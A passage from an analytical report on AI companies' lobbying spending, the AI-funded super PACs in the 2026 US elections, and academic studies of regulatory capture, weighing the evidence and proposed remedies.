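| Alphabet (Google) | 3.0 in Q3 alone | about 14.9 | 16.62 | 4.1 | 5.3 | under 5.9 |
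| Microsoft | 2.3 in Q3 alone | about 10.3 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2 to 5.9 |
| Meta | 5.1 in Q3 alone | about 24.3 | 26.29 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |

Most of these figures come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics and adds up the amounts in the companies' filings. Its *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* gives totals for 2025 and the change from 2024. The 2024 figures for the three largest companies can be calculated from these. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) cover early 2026. OpenAI's figure for 2023 comes from *AI Lobby Expands*, and Anthropic's for 2024 comes from PowerMap (2026).

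Some cells in the table give only upper limits. Anthropic must have spent less than $3.53 million in 2025, because Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Alphabet and Microsoft must each have spent less than $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, because Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta spent that amount, the most of any big technology company.

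Meta spent slightly more on lobbying in that quarter than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia combined. The comparison exaggerates Meta's lead on AI, though, because the big companies also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, privacy and copyright (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025).

Google's lobbying figures depend on whether a source counts Google or its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet files through more than one subsidiary, and Fortune (2026) put their combined spending in the first quarter of 2026 at $4.13 million. For the same quarter, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gave $2.9 million for Google. For 2025, Issue One's total differs by $3.5 million from the $13.1 million in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

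### Two totals for one quarter

In October 2026 the watchdog Project On Government Oversight reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September. But the companies' own filings add up to much less:

2.15 + 2.11 + 1.53 = $5.79 million

The news site Infobae attributed the discrepancy to accounting methods. OpenAI and Anthropic used the definition of lobbying in the disclosure law, while Nvidia used the one in the tax code. The tax definition also includes lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public, but it covers fewer contacts with executive officials. Nvidia's $2.15 million and Anthropic's $2.11 million are therefore not strictly comparable.

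However, this does not explain the missing $1.7 million. Each filing contains one total, and the three totals add up to the same amount whichever definitions the companies used.

Double counting is a more likely cause. A company with its own lobbyists must include the fees it pays to outside firms in its reported total, so anyone who adds the firms' separate reports to that total counts those fees twice. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* may have done this.

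Sources disagree about other figures too. Infobae puts Nvidia's 2025 spending at $6 million, while Issue One puts it at $4.95 million. Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* says Anthropic had spent just over $5.1 million since 2023 by the end of 2025, but the yearly figures in the table add up to $4.5 million at most. According to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI spent $1.8 million in the first half of 2025. A year later, the newspaper described $2.22 million as nearly double the earlier figure, which implies that the earlier figure was about $1.2 million.

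POGO found that spending rose 23 per cent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, while the companies' own filings show a rise of about 31 per cent.

### Who lobbied, and about what

More than 550 organisations lobbied the US federal government on AI in the first half of 2024, up from 460 in the whole of 2023. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, counted them by searching disclosure forms for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". The organisations include universities, insurers and think tanks as well as developers. The Financial Times counted just over 500 in the first half of 2025, so the number seems to have levelled off after 2024.

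Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. A hospital's lobbyist who raised AI once would count the same as one who worked only on AI. The number of lobbyists who named data centres rose from 78 in 2023 to 406 in 2025, according to Sludge (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025.

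European totals are rougher because such studies rely on companies' own estimates in the EU Transparency Register. Technology companies spent €151 million on EU lobbying in 2025, according to a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported by TechCentral.ie. The study found a rise of 55 per cent since 2021, which implies about €97 million that year. These figures cover the whole technology industry, not only AI.

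In its US lobbying filing for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic listed AI provisions in the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, Trump's order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", and a bill to make data centre developers pay for their electricity. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information, since competitors that exchange safety findings might otherwise be accused of collusion. Nvidia's list included export controls, competition policy and quantum computing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

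Anthropic and Nvidia both listed export controls in their lobbying filings, but the filings do not show that they wanted opposite things on chip sales to China. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that a listed subject does not show a company's view of each provision. A company can support a bill and try to rewrite one clause. Issue One accused Meta of seeking legal immunity for its industry in the negotiations over the Kids Online Safety Act, but a filing that named the bill would not have shown whether it did.

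Some of Anthropic's lobbying supported tighter rules, as did one of the two large AI networks in the 2026 elections. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### Leading the Future and Public First

Both networks are built around super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook that overrides state laws. Lau and colleagues list Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale among its first donors. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’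 biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Brockman also personally gave $25 million, nearly three times what OpenAI had spent on federal lobbying since 2023.

Leading the Future supports Democrats through its committee Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal law overriding state rules. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traced the network's methods to the cryptocurrency industry. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, was also a spokesman for Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to reward allies and punish opponents in both parties.

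Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and also has one arm for each party. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican one. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million, and that the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. Even with that condition, a grant for other work can free other donors' money for campaigning.

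Meta set up its own super PACs. One, the American Technology Excellence Project, pledged "tens of millions" for state candidates across the country, and another works in California. Totals for congressional races exclude most such spending.

The public cannot see all of the networks' donors or where all of their money goes. The nonprofits on both sides generally do not have to name their donors publicly. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's reporting. When a committee pays such a company, its report names the company but not whoever the company then pays. A watchdog alleged that this arrangement broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

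### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025 Leading the Future named Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, the New York state legislator behind the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Think Big initially spent $118,350 against him. Shortly afterwards Transformer reported that Governor Hochul was considering weakening his bill. The ads may have added to the pressure on her, but the timing is weak evidence of that because California's new law already offered a milder model.

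By the Democratic primary in June 2026, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge analysed federal filings and counted $21.3 million from both sides, almost $2 million less than the sum of those figures. Most of the difference probably comes from how people count Public First's spending, since the reports largely agree on Leading the Future's. If the lower total is right, Public First spent about $13.2 million.

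Bores lost even though his supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than three to two. Leading the Future could claim to have helped defeat a candidate who had written an AI law, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future also lost support over the campaign. OpenAI employees objected strongly, and Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

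The spending may still have worked as a threat. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told WIRED that the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into staying away from AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Election results would not show whether any legislators quietly dropped bills after watching Bores's race.

### South Carolina and the general election

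After the primaries, Leading the Future became cautious. It had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, and had $34 million in its accounts at its last report. Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, called the Republican senator, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote.

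Reports of spending in support of Graham range from $2 million to $4.8 million because they count different committees. American Mission spent more than $2 million, and Building the Future, a new committee closely linked to Leading the Future, spent most of the rest. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives the combined total. A syndicated story in NDTV Profit put the network's spending at "more than $4.1 million", which may reflect earlier filings.

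One defeat in a landslide cannot show that the money was useless or that it hurt the losing candidate. Democrats also won in Texas and other places they had not expected to win. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, quotes Carson as concluding that "being pro-data center can't help you". His view has some support in NBC's exit poll, where two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. But Andrews also campaigned on children's safety online, and the national swing would have helped her in any case.

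### What a winning record shows

According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 won (85 per cent), and Public First supported 17, of whom 10 won (59 per cent). The outlet listed two of Leading the Future's races as undecided, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi. Wins in both would raise the network's total to 43, or 90 per cent. NDTV Profit counted Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills, among Public First's winners, although he was only leading in early reports.

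The difference in success rates says little about influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose, for illustration, that a candidate in a safe seat has a 95 per cent chance of winning and one in a close race has a 50 per cent chance. A network that supports 40 safe candidates and 8 in close races can expect:

(40 × 0.95) + (8 × 0.5) = 42 wins out of 48

A network that supports 4 safe candidates and 13 in close races can expect:

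(4 × 0.95) + (13 × 0.5) = 10.3 wins out of 17

Both results are close to the real ones, and neither requires the money to have changed a single vote.

The national swing also distorts the comparison. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) found that all the general election spending by WinSenate, a Democratic group, was on the winning side, compared with 3 per cent for its Republican counterpart, SLF PAC. The gap reflects a good year for Democrats far more than a difference in skill. According to Fortune's tally in Stan's article, most of the Republicans supported by either AI network in close races lost.

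A fairer test would compare similar candidates in similar races, some with AI money and some without. Primaries would suit this test better than safe general election seats. Leading the Future said it concentrated on primaries because its money did more there to make candidates known. It spent $27.38 million on primaries and about $10 million on the general election.

Those sums come to about $37 million, below the $54 million network total that NDTV Profit reported. The rest presumably went to state races, general advertising and running costs. Ads for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, cost more than $2 million. Public First said it had put more than $63 million into the midterms, so the two networks together spent at least $117 million. Molly White's tracker, which Stan cites, gives a lower figure of $79 million for all AI super PACs because it counts only spending on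 68 House and Senate seats.

Even $117 million is only about a quarter of the $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the elections. Musk controls xAI, but he had many other political interests, so nobody can say how much of his spending was about AI.

Some of the winners did not share Leading the Future's aims. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that the network's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". But the network does not need all of its winners to agree with it, because a minority of senators can block a bill. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

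## What studies of industry influence found

Between 2024 and 2026, academics tried to find out what companies gained from their political spending, which the totals alone don't show. They interviewed policy experts, read company documents, counted the tactics described in news reports and traced the evidence that companies cited to regulators.

### Seventeen interviews

Wei and colleagues' definition of capture requires both industry influence and a policy that harms the public. The experts they interviewed in January and February 2024 included a congressional staffer, academics, think-tank staff and grantmakers at a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

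| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that regulation would lose America an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Dinners, private meetings and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories that cannot afford enough computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
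| Status | 7 | Dismissing outside critics as out of date |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles, and events run jointly with news outlets |

Agenda-setting often happens before anyone drafts a rule. One expert described workshops where companies framed the main risks of AI for policymakers. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Experts also pointed to the White House commitments of 2023, which gave lawmakers a ready-made idea of responsible conduct. Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting is not always harmful.

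Academic capture can happen without a company paying anyone to change their mind. The company can fund the jobs of researchers who already agree with it, or invite them onto advisory boards, so that their views have more influence than those of their colleagues.

Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none, but most did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

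These findings are opinions from 17 interviews. The researchers did not choose the interviewees at random, and the table of mechanisms may have prompted some of the answers. Only four experts called donations and gifts an important channel, but that result may be out of date because the interviews took place a year and a half before the super PAC Leading the Future started.

### Safety research as an argument against regulation

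Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, studied how companies use technology itself to influence the law. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about file-sharing networks such as Napster. Some technical choices help a company avoid the burden of an existing law, and others help it get a milder law in future. Wu concentrated on avoidance, while Yew and Judge argue that AI companies use technology for both.

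Their example of avoidance comes from Google's 2021 comments on the EU's draft AI Act. Google wanted the law to prioritize privacy techniques such as federated learning, in which a model learns from data that stays on users' devices. It then argued that a company using these techniques could not show that its data met the Act's requirements or give regulators direct access to the data.

Yew and Judge use safety tests to show how companies seek milder laws. In their safety frameworks, companies describe these tests as rigorous enough to determine when a model needs stronger safeguards. But when legislators propose binding rules, the same companies call the science of testing "nascent". OpenAI did so in a 2023 submission to the American government, and Anthropic did so in its response to SB 1047. Yew and Judge describe a loop in which more research makes the voluntary frameworks look scientific,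 while the fact that the research is unfinished remains a reason to delay legislation.

The companies' two claims can both be true, because a developer may trust a rough test enough to guide its own decisions but doubt that a state should write it into law. Anthropic also later endorsed SB 53, which made voluntary frameworks a legal requirement. The law still partly supports Yew and Judge's argument, because it let the companies decide what their frameworks contain.

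Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people. Their evidence is mostly a comparison of company statements with later laws. For instance, Google asked in 2021 for the AI Act to exclude open-source software, and the final Act contains an exemption. European developers such as Mistral also stood to gain from the exemption, so the match does not show that Google caused it.

### Counting tactics in the news

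In June 2026 Birhane, Angius and colleagues presented a much longer list of tactics in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, with 27 mechanisms in five categories. The list drew on earlier research on industries such as tobacco and oil, and on notes from seven experts who had met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. The mechanisms range from lobbying and bribery to "playing victim", in which a company complains in public that rules are unfair.

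Two members of the team then read each of 100 news articles and labelled the mechanisms they saw. The team drew 25 of the articles at random from a pool it had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and no capture in 11 of the articles. The most common justification for industry's position was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles.

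The totals depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the researchers' own pool but in 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. The researchers' articles averaged 3.2 mechanisms each, and the Reuters reports averaged 2.3. Labelling the articles also took a lot of judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled each case together and dropped any labels they could not agree on, but another pair of readers might have reached a different total.

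Many of the 249 instances would not count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. One of the most frequent labels was disregard for existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, but a company can break these laws without changing policy. Another mechanism covers governments that adopt the industry's framing of an issue, but a minister who says that rules slow innovation may have held that view before any contact with lobbyists.

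Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or how the tactics affected policy. But they urge policymakers to treat industry's influence as an "emergency", a stronger conclusion than a count of reported tactics can support. They also wrongly describe Trump's December 2025 order as a ban on state AI regulation.

### What companies cite to regulators

Another worry is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that only the companies can produce, which legal scholars call information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in responses to 40 federal requests for comment on AI. They removed duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, which reduced the total from 13,698 to 2,664. They then used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited. In a hand-labelled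 sample, the model found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations, depending on their format.

Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments of the same length from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, which suggests that companies speak from experience and leave legal arguments to their associations.

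Companies were not reliably more likely than others to cite their own work. Thirty-eight organisations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators. That conclusion is reasonable, but counting citations is a poor way to measure an information advantage. A developer that describes unpublished tests of its own model gives an agency information no university has, and may cite nothing. Because civil society groups cite many kinds of source, Tran and colleagues also suggest that these groups act as "honest brokers" who widen the choices before regulators. But they did not record what each comment argued for, and a campaigner can cite many kinds of source in support of a single option.

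They could not test whether the comments changed anything, partly because many of the requests had not led to regulation. The research they review on other subjects is mixed. Early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than other commenters, but later studies with more data found that they did. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a comment, it had made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-funded groups whose advice they then rejected, so a citation in the explanation of a final rule does not show that a company got its way. Love's explanation is that citing these groups makes a rule easier to defend in court.

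### Rivals, experts and advocates

The interviews offer little support for the classic account of capture, in which large companies seek strict rules to keep rivals out. Only three of the 17 touched on competition. In one, an expert said AI developers had no reason to build such barriers because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That no longer holds, as California's 2025 law centres on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In another, an economist said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs billions, an argument that still has force. OpenAI and Microsoft did call for licensing in 2023, but by 2025 OpenAI, Google and Meta were mostly asking governments to remove rules.

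In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, accepts that AI companies could gain great influence over a central regulator, even without corruption. But he also expects trouble from lawyers, doctors, banks, universities and media companies, whose income AI threatens and who could lobby the same regulator for protection. The public might then lose useful technology, and AI companies might lose customers. Wei and colleagues studied only the AI industry's influence, so their interviews cannot test this prediction. *Law Proofing the Future* similarly warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect people from AI may expose them to capture. Having no regulator would not remove the problem, however, because Wei's interviewees also feared an absence of rules.

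Officials have defended close contact with companies by saying they could not have tested frontier models without it. The evidence for this is strong, since only OpenAI could supply the versions of its models that British testers used to check its safeguards in 2025. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic prove the government had agreed to regulate "in lockstep with" industry. That overstates the agreements, which regulated nothing. But the officials' need for access to the models does not show that access had to depend on the companies' consent. The EU's AI Office has the power to evaluate a model without it.

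Ted Cruz and other critics argue that the undue influence came from safety advocates. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture excludes this because it requires influence by industry. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, uses a wider definition that includes other special interest groups, and it notes that think tanks, campaign groups and academics all try to influence AI policy. Under that definition, Cruz's complaint describes a possible case of capture. Open Philanthropy's grants and RAND's help with Biden's executive order are well documented, but nobody has shown which provisions would have been different without them. Safety advocates also lost some major policy fights, including the one over SB 1047.

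Wei was a fellow at RAND, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for Wei and colleagues' study. A critic of RAND could fairly ask why the study looked only at influence by companies, though these ties do not make its findings wrong.

### Why influence is hard to prove

The studies document opinions, arguments, tactics and citations, but nobody can observe what the policy would have been without the companies. As the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued, a rule that matches one group's wishes is not by itself proof of regulatory capture.

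A match can still be informative, depending on how likely the policy was anyway. In terms of probability:

odds of influence after seeing the policy = odds before × (chance of the policy with influence ÷ chance of the policy without it)

Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a company influenced a decision. If officials would have chosen the policy 60 per cent of the time without the company and 90 per cent of the time with its help, the choice is 1.5 times as likely with that help, and seeing it raises the probability of influence only from 50 to 60 per cent. The adoption of a very specific request is stronger evidence. If officials would have thought of it unprompted only 5 per cent of the time, but would have adopted it 50 per cent of the time after lobbying, the choice is 10 times as likely with lobbying, and the probability of influence rises to 91 per cent.

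These invented numbers illustrate why the AI Act's exemption for minor tasks is better evidence of OpenAI's influence than the lack of an automatic high-risk label. The Commission already favoured leaving out that label in its original approach.

Failed requests matter as much as successful ones, because a researcher who collects only successes will overestimate the industry's influence. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 is useful because it listed the company's requests before the legislature acted, so anyone can count how many were refused and how many were granted.

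### The review window of June 2026

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 is a good test case for industry influence. The May draft set 90 days for voluntary government review of new models, and the final order cut this to 30 days after people in the industry objected.

| Element of capture | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Industry influenced officials | Largely met: several news outlets reported that the venture capitalist David Sacks got the May signing called off | A record of the calls, and whether Sacks was speaking for anyone but himself |
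| The influence shortened the review | Disputed: one unnamed source credits Sacks, and some companies had asked for 14 days, but OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly favoured the reviews | The drafts written between 21 May and 2 June, and officials' reasons for choosing 30 days |
| The shorter review harms the public | Disputed: testers have less time to find dangers, but a small testing centre has fewer models to handle at once | Examples of tests that need more than 30 days, and whether developers would have offered longer |

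It is also unclear what to compare the order with. After Trump cancelled the May ceremony, Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn’t* told companies that federal AI safety regulation was "on indefinite hold". If the alternative was a 90-day review, the objections shortened the government's time with each model by up to 60 days. But if Trump would otherwise have signed nothing, the shorter period may be why he signed the order.

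Industry influence is therefore fairly well documented here, but capture has not been proven. More evidence may be slow to appear. Techdirt, quoting Axios, reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework that sets out how the reviews work, so outsiders will struggle to judge whether 30 days is enough.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

Wei and colleagues most urgently recommend building expertise in government and civil society, with full funding for NIST and public computing power for researchers. This would make officials less dependent on what companies tell them. But Britain's experience shows that experts are of limited use when a company can withhold its model. Expertise may also change what legislators want. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical staff in Congress made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Companies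 may welcome that, though some of the rules that experts persuade legislators to drop are presumably bad.

Most of the interviewees doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb industry's influence. One thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Existing registers support this view, since they rarely show what lobbyists asked for. Governments would reveal more by publishing each draft of a rule, along with the submissions they received before the next draft. Researchers could then see which requests came before a change and which ones officials turned down.

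Stricter limits on moving between government and industry would have drawbacks. A ban on hiring from AI companies would have kept Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, out of the US AI Safety Institute. A waiting period for officials who leave is easier to justify, as Elizabeth Kelly's move from the institute to Anthropic shows. One interviewee said that government ethics offices often know too little about the AI industry to recognise a conflict of interest.

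Others would move part of the regulator's job to private bodies. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license private regulators, which would compete to sell their services to AI companies. Officials might then supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. The paper acknowledges that a private regulator could help its customers cheat. Yew and Judge compare the outside evaluators that companies already use to credit-rating agencies, which had reason to give good ratings to the banks that paid them. The White House Accord of September 2026 has the same flaw, because each company hires its own auditor. One of Wei's interviewees suggested independent funding for auditors, which would address this flaw more directly than a code of ethics.

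Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against the tobacco industry, which called for a clear separation between officials and companies and for binding rules on any contact between them. Rules on contact would work well enough for AI, but full separation would not. A health ministry can buy cigarettes and test them, but governments cannot buy unreleased models, so separation would end testing before release unless a law forced companies to hand their models over.

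They also recommend public campaigns and investigative journalism. They cite research on climate activism, which found strong evidence that activism can shift public opinion but only moderate evidence that it influences voting or what politicians say. The case for journalism is easier to make from the AI industry's own record, since a Time reporter revealed OpenAI's 2022 requests to the EU.
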